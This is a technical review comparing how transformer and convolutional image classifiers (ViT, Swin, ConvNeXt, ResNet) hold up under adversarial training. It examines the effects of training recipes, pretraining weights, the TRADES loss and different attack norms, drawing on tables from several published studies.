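If layout matters more than attention, Swin, a hierarchical transformer that merges its patches in stages, should do about as well as ConvNeXt. Singh and colleagues did not have the computing budget to include Swin, but in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained Swin, ConvNeXt and ViT with the same recipe for the ARES-Bench benchmark.

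The recipe uses AdamW for 300 epochs, with a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and no weight decay. It also uses a three-step attack at 4/255 and heavy augmentation with RandAugment, MixUp and random erasing. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

| Version | ViT | Swin | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 43.7 | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| B | 49.7 | 57.3 | 56.8 |
| L | not adversarially trained | 62.3 | 60.1 |

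The B versions are almost equal in size. Swin-B beats ViT-B by 7.6 points, though both use attention, and beats ConvNeXt-B by only 0.5. This fits the isotropic comparison well. (In the S row, ViT-S has less than half as many parameters as the other two.)

The 7.6-point gap probably overstates the effect of layout. Swin also differs from ViT in using local windows, and the recipe suited Swin better. Liu and colleagues took their basic settings from Swin's normal training and chose the refinements by testing them on Swin-S. They report no similar search for ViT or ConvNeXt. The refinements raised Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6%, with RandAugment adding 1.0 point, MixUp 5.2, label smoothing 0.5 and weight averaging 0.2.

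ViT-B can do better than it did here. Another group trained a standard ViT-B for 300 epochs with a two-step attack, and Singh and colleagues list its score as 53.5% on the usual 5,000 images. On the same images, Liu and colleagues' Swin-B scores 56.2% and their ConvNeXt-B 55.8%. The hierarchical networks still lead, but by less than three points.

A third group found the same pattern. After 90 epochs of training with a three-step attack, its Swin-B scored 48.1% and its ViT-B 43.0%. The Swin-B score is eight points below Liu and colleagues' score for the same architecture, so the training mattered at least as much as the choice between Swin and ViT.

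Swin leads ConvNeXt at all three sizes, but by only 13, 5 and 22 images out of 1,000. On the larger set of 5,000, Swin-B leads ConvNeXt-B by 17 images, which could easily be chance. Swin-L's 2.2-point lead is the largest, but the two networks may have started from different weights. Liu and colleagues write that they used weights pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K to train bigger networks, but they do not specify whether both Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L used them. Because the training recipe was also developed on Swin, the results are best read as a rough tie.

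Liu and colleagues write early in their paper that adversarial training on transformers "performs much better than CNNs", but they later write that convolutional networks can be competitive, though slightly worse. The first statement fits only the older ResNets, whose scores ranged from 34.1% for ResNet-50 to 46.7% for ResNet-152.

Liu and colleagues trained those ResNets, including the ResNet-101 used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, with a separate recipe that used SGD and only 95 epochs. They explain that some of the transformer settings did not suit ResNets. But their substitute recipe was not very good either, since an older published ResNet-50 scored 36.9% on the same images, 2.8 points more than theirs. The gap between the ResNets and the newer networks is therefore partly due to differences in training.

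They attribute the robustness of Swin and ConvNeXt to modern design features other than self-attention: cutting the input into patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers. The near-tie between Swin and ConvNeXt supports excluding self-attention. However, they did not test the other features separately, and Singh and colleagues' results are evidence against the explanation based on patches. Replacing the patch layer with a convolutional stem did not lower ℓ∞ robustness in any of Singh and colleagues' main comparisons. They also replaced the convolutional stem of InternImage, a newer convolutional network, with a patch layer, and it scored 47.0% with either one.

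### The public leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks adversarially trained networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 30 networks in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking for ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, apparently none newer than 2024. In February 2025, seven of the top 24 entries in that ranking were Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt and Swin networks or models built on them, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

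The two families' more recent scores are still close. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists a Swin-L at 58.92% and a ConvNeXt-L at 58.22%, both with MeanSparse, an addition that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. The paper compares only a selection of networks, so its list does not show which entry is first on the full leaderboard. Both entries probably build on Liu and colleagues' networks. If so, they are close to a matched pair, with the same doubt about their starting weights.

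Most other pairs on the leaderboard are not matched, because RobustBench standardizes the attack and the test images but accepts networks trained in any way. Wang and colleagues also list Swin-B at 56.16% and ViT-B with a convolutional stem at 54.66%. Liu and colleagues trained this Swin-B for 300 epochs with a three-step attack, while the ViT-B started from pretrained weights and was trained for 250 epochs with a two-step attack. Swin-B's adversarial training therefore used 60% more passes per image, which may account for some or all of its 1.5-point lead.

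Scale can outweigh all of these differences. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images. That is 12 points above the Swin-L with MeanSparse, but showing that attention helped would require training a convolutional network of similar size on the same images.

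## How much does pretraining decide the verdict?

Many of the networks in these comparisons could already classify images before their adversarial training began. This pretraining can change robust accuracy by more than a change of architecture usually does, and it can help in three different ways:

- More data: the network has learned from images outside the dataset used for adversarial training. A common source is ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes.
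- Better starting weights from the same data: the network trains normally on ImageNet, then adversarially on the same images.
- Adversarial pretraining: the network has already had adversarial training, usually on ImageNet, before researchers adapt it to another dataset or a larger radius.

Differences in pretraining can look like effects of architecture. In some early comparisons, only the transformers had learned from extra data. Pretrained starting weights can skew a comparison even when both networks get them, because one may benefit more. In the 50-epoch runs by Singh and colleagues, these weights added 7.3 points for ViT-S and 4.5 for ConvNeXt-T.

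Adversarial pretraining can create a larger false lead when only one of the models has had it. Singh and colleagues took a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem that was already robust on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10, where it reached 55.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A small XCiT transformer that was also robust on ImageNet beforehand reached 56.14%. The DeiT-S that Mo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 started from normal ImageNet weights and reached 47.40% at the same radius, 8.6 points below the ConvNeXt-T.

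### Random weights on CIFAR-10

Mo and colleagues adversarially trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10, starting from either random weights or weights from normal ImageNet pretraining. The network that started from random weights underfit, classifying only about 30% of its training images correctly under attack. Pretraining raised robust accuracy by about 20 points in the training curves and by about 16 points in the final AutoAttack tests. Imagenette results were similar.

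They concluded that transformers need pretraining to fit the data during adversarial training. This is probably true of models trained on small datasets for 40 epochs, but not in general. On the full ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues' DeiT-S reached 37.90% and Liu and colleagues' ViT-B reached 49.7%, both starting from random weights.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so starting from ImageNet weights also brings in information from about 25 times as many images. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more data from that of a better starting point. Mo and colleagues also tried weights pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, which gave no further gain and slightly lowered robustness.

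Their ResNet-50 also started from ImageNet weights, and it beat DeiT-S by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. Without pretraining, the transformer might have been much further behind. Testing this would require a ResNet-50 trained from random weights, but they report no convolutional network trained that way.

### Larger datasets and other kinds of pretraining

Singh and colleagues wanted to make better use of ImageNet without adding images, so their main runs used weights trained on ImageNet alone. They also tried weights trained first on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues compared pretrained weights with random ones. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 after adversarial training on ImageNet. The first three rows are from Singh and colleagues and the last three from Liu and colleagues.

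| Network | Usual start | Robust accuracy | Alternative start | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, 50 epochs | ImageNet | 46.5 | ImageNet-21K | 46.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, 300 epochs | ImageNet | 48.6 | ImageNet-21K | 48.3 |
| ViT-B, 50 epochs | ImageNet | 50.0 | ImageNet-21K | 49.6 |
| Swin-B | random | 57.3 | ImageNet-21K | 57.4 |
| Swin-B | random | 57.3 | SimMIM | 55.9 |
| ViT-B | random | 49.7 | CLIP | 42.8 |

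ImageNet-21K weights never changed the result by more than 0.4 points. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L may have started from different weights. This is less of a concern because, for Swin-B, the choice between random and ImageNet-21K weights changed the outcome on only one image in 1,000. Larger networks might benefit more from extra data, though, so some doubt remains.

Liu and colleagues found that the pretrained Swin-B did learn faster, and by epoch 100 it was about as robust as the network trained from random weights. Good starting weights therefore seem to replace some adversarial training, so they would matter most in short runs. Singh and colleagues measured the gains of 7.3 and 4.5 points after only 50 epochs and report no 300-epoch runs from random weights, so both gains might shrink with longer training.

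Starting weights also affect which training recipes work. Singh and colleagues failed to train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation. The same kind of augmentation made ConvNeXt-T more robust when training started from standard ImageNet weights. A comparison from random weights could therefore make ConvNeXt look fragile even though better starting weights would have prevented the failure.

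The two other kinds of pretraining, SimMIM and CLIP, lowered robustness. SimMIM trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, and CLIP trains it to match images with their captions. Starting from CLIP weights lowered ViT-B's robust accuracy by 6.9 points and its clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's image network depends on the text network it was trained with, and has to be largely rebuilt when used alone. Later experiments suggest that the way they trained it may also have contributed.

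### Forty pretrained networks on small datasets

The largest study of starting weights is *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. Of its 40 pretrained networks, 18 are based on attention, 17 are convolutional and 5 are hybrids. The researchers trained each network with two losses on six datasets: aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, satellite images of land use, and the general-purpose Caltech101. Each dataset has between 1,020 and 6,922 training images.

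The researchers used three fine-tuning protocols. Two updated all the weights, one for 50 epochs and the other for 5, and the third updated only the final layer for 50 epochs. Every run used a ten-step attack at 4/255 in ℓ∞, AdamW and the same light augmentation. The researchers tuned the learning rates, weight decay and schedule.

They then tested each network on unmodified images, on ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow, and under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. With six datasets, this gives 30 tests per protocol. To combine them, they used the Borda score, which comes from voting theory:

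$$B(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{30}\big(m_v-\mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big)$$

Here, i is a pretrained network combined with one of the losses, rank_v(i) is its place in test v, and m_v is the number of places in that test. There are 80 combinations, so without ties first place earns 79 points and last place earns none. The highest possible total is 2,370.

ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K (called ImageNet-22k in the study), came first after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Its Borda score of 2,281 is equivalent to placing about fourth in an average test. A convolutional network also had the highest Borda score on each of the six datasets.

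The Borda score ignores the size of each lead, so the researchers also added up the 30 accuracies. Dividing by 30 gives an average of 66.0% for the winning ConvNeXt-B and 60.2% for a Swin-B, the best attention-based network by this measure.

Both scores measure something broader than robust accuracy. Only one test in five uses the kind of attack the networks trained against, and two in five involve no attack. So a network can rank high partly because it adapts well to a new dataset.

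### How the loss affects the ranking

One of the two losses was that of ordinary adversarial training. The other was TRADES:

$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes wrong answers on the unmodified image x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between x and the adversarial example x′. A larger β puts more weight on stable predictions and less on correct answers for unmodified images. The researchers fixed β at 1 so that TRADES would not have an extra setting to tune.

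TRADES gave better results overall. On average it raised the Borda scores of convolutional and hybrid networks but made little difference for attention-based ones. The researchers suggest that convolutional networks tend to overfit to local patterns and that TRADES counteracts this. They did not test this explanation directly, and some attention-based networks also gained a lot. The average accuracy of EVA02-B, a large vision transformer, rose from 43.9% to 58.7%. The winning ConvNeXt-B had a smaller gain, from 53.3% to 66.0%.

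The advantage of convolutional networks is less clear with ordinary adversarial training. ConvNeXt-B still had the highest Borda score, but Swin-B had the highest average accuracy, 55.9% against 53.3%. So the choice of loss can change which family appears better, as augmentation can on ImageNet.

The training loss also affects how useful CLIP weights are. With ordinary adversarial training, ViT-B averaged 28.5% starting from CLIP weights and 37.7% starting from ImageNet weights. With TRADES, the averages were 42.8% and 41.7%. Liu and colleagues' poor result with CLIP may therefore come partly from the loss they used.

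### Did ConvNeXt-B win because of its architecture?

The table, drawn from the full rankings, compares large networks with similar pretraining. It shows their average accuracy over the 30 tests, in percent, after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES.

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.7 | 41.7 | not tested |
| ImageNet-22k | 66.0 | 30.7 | not tested |
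| ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 56.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| CLIP | 64.7 | 42.8 | not tested |
| CLIP, then ImageNet | 48.8 | 50.8 | not tested |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet | 55.4 | 30.9 | not tested |

ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B in five of the six rows, by 13 to 35 points. ViT-B wins the other by two points, though ConvNeXt-B had an extra stage of pretraining in that row, on 12,000 ImageNet classes. ConvNeXt-B's advantage is therefore fairly consistent, but its size depends heavily on the starting weights. Pretraining alone changes ViT-B's average by up to 25 points and ConvNeXt-B's by up to 17.

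The comparison with Swin-B is much closer. With the only pretraining setup tested for both models, Swin-B has the higher average accuracy, while ConvNeXt-B has a slightly higher Borda score, 2,001 against 1,990. ConvNeXt-B ranked first overall with weights pretrained on ImageNet-22k alone, a setup the researchers did not test for Swin-B. They tested seven pretrained versions of ConvNeXt-B and only one of Swin-B, so ConvNeXt-B had many more chances to come first.

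This uneven selection also limits what the study can show about convolution. All seven of its large convolutional networks are ConvNeXt-B, and eight of its ten large attention-based networks are ViT-B. The family averages for large networks therefore mostly compare ConvNeXt with ViT. These also differ in layout, which mattered more on ImageNet than the choice between attention and convolution.

The evidence for ConvNeXt is stronger among medium-sized networks. With ImageNet weights and TRADES, ConvNeXt-T averaged 52.0%, compared with 33.3% for Swin-T. But ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, averaged only 29.6%, so convolution alone doesn't explain ConvNeXt-T's result.

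Extra pretraining data had a larger effect here than on ImageNet. Replacing ImageNet weights with ImageNet-22k weights raised ConvNeXt-B's average by 11 points and lowered ViT-B's by 11. One likely reason is that a large network can learn little from a few thousand training images, so its results depend more on pretraining. But the public weights also came from different normal-training recipes, which could explain some of the change.

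Tuning is another possible source of error. The researchers gave each configuration 140 minutes of computing time instead of a fixed number of trials, so they could test fewer settings on slower networks. They argue that this reflects the limits developers face. The time limit probably doesn't explain ConvNeXt-B's win, because ConvNeXt-B is one of the slower networks in the study, but it may have left some other large networks poorly tuned. No network had more than about 90 million parameters, and the researchers note that attention-based networks might do better at larger sizes.

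The winner also changes with less fine-tuning. After only five epochs, adversarially pretrained convolutional networks took the top four places. Fine-tuned with ordinary adversarial training, a ResNet-50 that was already robust on ImageNet came 2nd out of 80, while one with normal weights came 75th. When only the final layer was trained, an adversarially pretrained DeiT-S, a transformer, took the top two places, one with each loss.

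After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, by contrast, the best adversarially pretrained network ranked only ninth. Adversarial pretraining seems most useful when there is little time to change the weights. The shorter protocols also produced much worse networks, with average accuracies of about 30% or less, so their rankings are weak evidence of which network is best after proper training.

### Starting with a weaker attack

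A fixed attack radius can prevent a pretrained network from adapting to a new dataset. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned normally pretrained networks against attacks with a constant radius of 4/255. One network took about 10 epochs on Caltech and 25 on the cars dataset to pass 5% clean accuracy, whereas accuracy began to rise in the first epoch under normal fine-tuning. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

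They solved much of this problem by starting training without an attack, then steadily raising the attack radius until it reached its full value for the last epochs. The table shows percent accuracy under attack at radius 4/255 after training with a fixed radius and with a gradually rising one.

| Pretrained network | Caltech, fixed | Caltech, rising | Cars, fixed | Cars, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
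| ResNet-50 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 2.9 | 19.3 |
| ViT | 41.6 | 41.7 | 4.9 | 19.1 |
| Swin | 57.2 | 56.4 | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 61.5 | 61.5 | 43.2 | 57.7 |
| ViT with CLIP weights | 15.5 | 46.6 | 3.0 | 58.6 |
| ConvNeXt with CLIP weights | 42.1 | 52.7 | 1.6 | 74.1 |

On the cars dataset, ConvNeXt with CLIP weights came last with a fixed radius, at 1.6%, but first when the radius was not fixed. That low score was a training failure, like the collapses on ImageNet. The CLIP networks improved on Caltech too, which is further reason to think that Liu and colleagues' CLIP result depended on their training method.

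*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also used a fixed radius, so similar failures may have lowered some of its scores. They might also help explain why TRADES succeeded, because its first term trains on unmodified images from the beginning, which could let a network learn the new classes before it becomes robust. Nobody has tested this directly.

A rising radius does not always improve robustness. On a dataset of dog breeds, it raised ConvNeXt's clean accuracy from 68.9% to 78.4% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 31.6% to 26.3%. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore prefer a measure they call expected robustness, the average accuracy over all radii from zero to the target. By this measure, the rising radius was better for all six networks on all five datasets, including the dog breeds.

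The starting weights affected how far ConvNeXt led more than whether it led. With a rising radius, ConvNeXt was more robust than ViT at 4/255 on all five datasets, by 10.6 to 38.6 points. When both used CLIP weights, it still led on all five, but by 5.0 to 16.8 points. But unequal pretraining could reverse the order. On the cars dataset, ViT with CLIP weights scored 58.6%, while ConvNeXt without them scored 57.7%.

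## Does a tie under one kind of attack hold under others?

In 2021, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S tied under ℓ∞ attacks, the kind they had trained against. They were still close under ℓ∞ attacks when Singh and colleagues tested them again, with 35.54% for ResNet-50 and 36.56% for DeiT-S. But DeiT-S did much better under two kinds of attack that neither had trained against. It scored 41.40% to ResNet-50's 18.16% under ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 2, and 21.82% to ResNet-50's 3.90% under ℓ1 attacks with a radius of 75.

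Croce and Hein had already found a similar ℓ2 gap on 1,000 images, where ResNet-50 kept 15.6% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 40.1%. They also tested an attack that can change up to 100 pixels by any amount. Under that attack, ResNet-50 kept 5.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 24.5%.

These attacks differ from ℓ∞ attacks mainly in how much they can concentrate a change. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 2 spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values changes each value by about 1.3/255, well within the 4/255 that both networks trained against. A perturbation of the same length confined to one square of 16 × 16 pixels can change each value there by about 18/255. ResNet-50 seems to have learned to resist faint changes across the whole image, but not stronger changes in a few places.

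### Training directly against ℓ2 attacks

ResNet-50 can resist ℓ2 attacks when trained against them. In Debenedetti and colleagues' ℓ2 training at a radius of 3, ResNet-50 with GELU reached 35.60% accuracy under attack, compared with 36.20% for DeiT-S. Its accuracy at the smaller radius of 2 can only be higher, so this ResNet-50 is about twice as robust to ℓ2 attacks as the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

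The two older networks are therefore similarly robust against the kind of attack they trained on, but they differ in how much of that robustness carries over to other kinds. Convolution also doesn't seem to hurt robustness when networks train directly against ℓ2 attacks, since ConvNeXt-T beat DeiT-S by 5.2 points in that setting.

### How much the recipe matters

The 2021 networks were trained with different recipes, so DeiT-S's ℓ2 robustness might come from AdamW or heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues' comparison includes several versions of each architecture, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. One DeiT-S comes from EasyRobust, a software library that includes trained networks. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

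| Network | Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Bai and colleagues | 35.54 | 18.16 | 3.90 |
| ResNet-50 | another group, three-step attack | 33.18 | 18.88 | 3.82 |
| DeiT-S | Bai and colleagues | 36.56 | 41.40 | 21.82 |
| DeiT-S | EasyRobust | 39.24 | 32.18 | 10.54 |
| DeiT-S | Singh and colleagues, 300 epochs | 44.04 | 37.52 | 15.12 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti and colleagues | 44.40 | 45.32 | 21.76 |
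| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues, 300 epochs | 48.60 | 38.02 | 14.88 |

The training recipe clearly matters, since ℓ2 scores vary by 9.2 points across versions of DeiT-S and by 7.3 across versions of ConvNeXt-T. For both models, the version with the best ℓ∞ score is not the best under ℓ2 attacks. Convolution alone can't explain ResNet-50's weaker result, because one version of ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, beats every DeiT-S in the table under ℓ2 attacks. RobArch-S, found in a search for more robust ResNet-style designs, also reached 39.88%.

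Changes to training that improve robustness to ℓ∞ attacks can reduce robustness to other attacks. In Singh and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt-T initialized from pretrained weights scored 41.6% under ℓ∞ attacks and 42.4% under ℓ2 attacks. Adding heavy augmentation and longer training raised its ℓ∞ score by 7.0 points but lowered its ℓ2 score by 4.4. However, the same two changes improved both scores for ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem.

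ResNet-50 stayed behind under every training recipe in these studies. When Croce and Hein trained one with AdamW, it reached only 19.2% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks on their 1,000 images, while a ConvNeXt-T they trained in the same setup reached 30.6%. ConvNeXt-T has no attention either, so part of the gap comes from something else in ResNet-50's architecture.

### The first layer

Croce and Hein changed ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T step by step to find out which part was responsible. Each version got the same short adversarial training of 16 epochs. The table shows the individual changes that most affected ℓ2 robustness, measured in percent on 1,000 images.

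| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| with GELU | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| with depthwise convolutions and greater width | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| with a patch layer | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| with a patch layer and GELU | 33.4 | 37.6 |

Changing only ResNet-50's first layer to a patch layer more than doubled ℓ2 accuracy and left ℓ∞ accuracy almost unchanged. The patch layer works on separate squares of the image, whereas the original filters overlap. Croce and Hein also tested switching only to GELU, the change that had produced the tie with DeiT-S, and it slightly lowered ℓ2 accuracy.

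Their conjecture starts from the relation between the two distances for a perturbation x with d values:

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

√d is about 388 for a whole ImageNet image, so the two threat models can differ greatly, but it is only about 7 for the 48 values in a patch of 4 × 4 pixels. Croce and Hein suggest that a patch layer reduces the problem's dimension by working on separate groups of pixels, so robustness to one kind of attack helps more against the other.

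The later stem experiments count against the part of this explanation that depends on separate patches. Convolutional stems use overlapping filters, yet replacing the patch layer with a convolutional stem raised ℓ2 accuracy further in most of Singh and colleagues' comparisons. The table gives their ℓ2 results in percent for the three small networks under the four shared recipes.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T with stem | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | ViT-S with stem |
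|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 28.9 | 20.8 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 40.0 | 39.2 |
| + pretrained start | 42.4 | 38.3 | 34.5 | 42.4 | 46.2 | 47.1 |
| + heavy augmentation | 38.1 | 36.5 | 37.3 | 47.8 | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| + long training | 38.0 | 36.6 | 37.5 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 50.4 |

After long training, the stem adds 10.4 points for ConvNeXt-T, 12.6 for Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and 12.9 for ViT-S. These gains are much larger than the stem's effect on ℓ∞ accuracy. They aren't explained by the extra normal training that the versions with stems received, because ConvNeXt-T reached 47.8% with or without that training in the 50-epoch runs with heavy augmentation.

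Attention seems to contribute little to robustness once the networks have stems. Under ℓ2 attacks, ViT-S and its convolutional counterpart, Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, are within 1.2 points of each other with every recipe, and each leads with two of the four. Under ℓ1 attacks, the convolutional network leads with all four recipes, by 1.2 to 3.7 points.

Without stems, which model is more robust depends on the starting weights. ViT-S leads Isotropic ConvNeXt-S by 14.7 points under ℓ2 attacks when both start from random weights, but trails by 3.8 when both start from pretrained weights. Someone who trained both from scratch for 50 epochs could easily have attributed ViT-S's lead to attention, even though the lead disappears with better starting weights.

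Singh and colleagues call it an open question why the stem helps so much. Smaller filters seemed to help in ConvNeXt-T. With a stem of two layers that each halved the grid, accuracy against ℓ2 attacks was 38.8% when the first layer had 7 × 7 filters, 44.2% with 5 × 5 and 47.8% with 3 × 3. But the difference between 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 almost vanished when both networks started from well-trained weights. In ViT-S, stems that began with 7 × 7 filters did about as well against ℓ2 attacks as the chosen 3 × 3 design, and better against ℓ1 attacks.

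### Larger networks

The transformer's advantage is clearer among the large networks. After 250 epochs, ViT-B with a stem scored 56.3% under ℓ2 attacks and 32.1% under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 49.1% and 23.3% for ConvNeXt-B with a stem. Under ℓ∞ attacks, ConvNeXt-B was 1.5 points ahead.

The choice of stem may explain part of the gap. Singh and colleagues could not search stem designs for ConvNeXt-B as fully as they did for the small networks. The stem they chose added only 1.6 points in ℓ2 after 50 epochs, far less than ConvNeXt-T gained. But ViT-B also led without stems, by 3.6 points in ℓ2 and 9.4 in ℓ1, so a poor stem can't explain the whole gap.

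The transformer's lead also does not grow steadily with size. In the medium pair with stems, ConvNeXt-S scored 50.9% under ℓ2 attacks and ViT-M 50.6%, although ViT-M was 2.5 points ahead under ℓ1 attacks. The large pair shows that a transformer can carry over more robustness to other kinds of attack than a convolutional network of equal size trained with the same recipe, but it is the only such pair with long training.

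### Twenty architectures on smaller datasets

The broadest evidence that transformers' robustness transfers better to other kinds of attack comes from *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind ARES-Bench. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, for 100 epochs with AdamW, then tested each with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Their main measure was worst-case accuracy, which counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

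The paper describes the training as aligned, and it mostly was, but the appendix lists a learning rate of 0.001 for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and 0.00025 for some of the transformers. The table gives selected results in percent. The first four columns of figures are for CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack used for ℓ∞ and PGD for the other two.

| Network | Type | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Worst case | Worst case, Imagenette |
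|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | hierarchical transformer | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 | 52.68 |
| CoAtNet | hybrid | 39.85 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 | 43.89 |
| ViT | transformer | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 | 31.75 |
| MLP-Mixer | linear layers only | 31.81 | 29.27 | 36.50 | 27.42 | 38.88 |
| VGG | convolutional | 41.66 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 | 44.68 |
| Swin | hierarchical transformer | 41.31 | 26.58 | 30.47 | 25.04 | 32.41 |
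| WideResNet | convolutional | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 | 42.50 |
| ResNet | convolutional | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 | 0.21 |
| CvT | transformer with convolutions | 33.67 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 | 48.60 |

On CIFAR-10 the ResNets do best against the attack they trained on and much worse against the others. Liu, Tang and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tend to overfit to the training attack. A ResNet and a transformer named ViTAE each have about 23 million parameters, but their worst-case accuracies are 14.3% and 28.1%, so size doesn't explain the difference.

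The pattern fits ResNets better than convolutional networks in general. VGG, a plain convolutional network from 2014, slightly beats Swin on CIFAR-10 and beats ViT by 12.9 points on Imagenette. Some rankings also change greatly between datasets. CvT is last of the 20 on CIFAR-10 but third on Imagenette, while ViT falls from third to thirteenth. ConvNeXt was not among the 20, so the study has no modern convolutional network to compare with the newer transformers.

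Training can also change how much robustness carries over to other attacks. A second Imagenette experiment used stronger augmentation and gradually increased the attack's radius and number of steps. These changes were meant to bring the training closer to the best for each network. WideResNet's ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 46.7% to 59.6%, but its worst-case accuracy fell from 42.5% to 5.7%. PVTv2 improved on both measures.

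The main conclusion held under TRADES, the training loss that also rewards stable predictions. TRADES raised ResNet's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 21.6%, but PVTv2 still ranked first at 35.6%.

On the full ImageNet, ViT led a ResNet-101 by only 24.8% to 20.1% in worst-case accuracy. Its lead was 2.9 points under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, 2.4 under ℓ2 attacks and 1.5 under ℓ1 attacks, so this comparison gives little sign that the transformer's robustness transfers better to other kinds of attack. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 figures come from PGD, which may overstate robustness, and a stronger attack could widen or narrow those gaps.

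### Does sparsity explain it?

Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to sparse weights, meaning that many weights are close to zero. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Low complexity guarantees a smaller gap between performance on training and test images. For linear classifiers under attack, they cite the bound

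$$R_S(\hat{F}) \le R_S(F) + \epsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here R_S(F̂) and R_S(F) are the complexities with and without the attack, ε is the radius, d is the number of input values and n is the number of training images. Θ limits the ℓp norm of the weights. The factor involving d is √d when p is 2, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, but it is 1 whatever d is when p is 1. Limiting the ℓ1 norm tends to push weights towards zero, so the paper associates sparsity with better generalization. It extends the argument to a simplified transformer block by treating attention as roughly linear.

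To compare real networks, they measured sparsity as the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest weight. It was 0.65 for ViT and 0.63 for PVTv2, but only 0.15 for ResNet and 0.11 for WideResNet. Across the 19 networks with a usable figure, the rank correlation between sparsity and worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 0.66. Two large exceptions are BoTNet, a hybrid that is the sparsest at 0.77 but only thirteenth in worst-case accuracy, and VGG, which does fairly well with a sparsity of 0.12.

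Direct tests suggest that sparsity has a small effect. Adding an ℓ1 penalty to ResNet's training improved its worst-case accuracy by about two points at best, while the gap to some transformers was 10 to 20 points. On ImageNet, ViT and ResNet had almost the same sparsity (0.95 and 0.92). The theory also doesn't fully match the experiments, because its bound applies to new images under one kind of attack, while the experiments test new kinds of attack.

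Two of their other experiments also suggest that robustness depends on how networks process the image. Shrinking PVTv2's patches from 4 pixels wide to single pixels raised its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 38.2% to 46.6%, but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy from 35.8% to 23.5% and its ℓ1 accuracy from 46.1% to 24.8%. The reduced ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracies are almost the same as WideResNet's, even though PVTv2 still uses attention.

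Another experiment replaced attention with convolution in CoAtNet, one stage at a time. Worst-case accuracy was 30.3% with three attention stages and 27.6% with none. Attention may help a little, but the fully convolutional version still scored almost twice as high as ResNet.

### Robustness that carries over after fine-tuning

Convolutional networks that are robust to ℓ∞ attacks can also resist other attacks very well when they start from good pretrained weights. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, convolutional networks led on all six datasets. The best configurations for Caltech101 and the satellite images kept more than 80% accuracy in all five kinds of test, including ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks not used in training.

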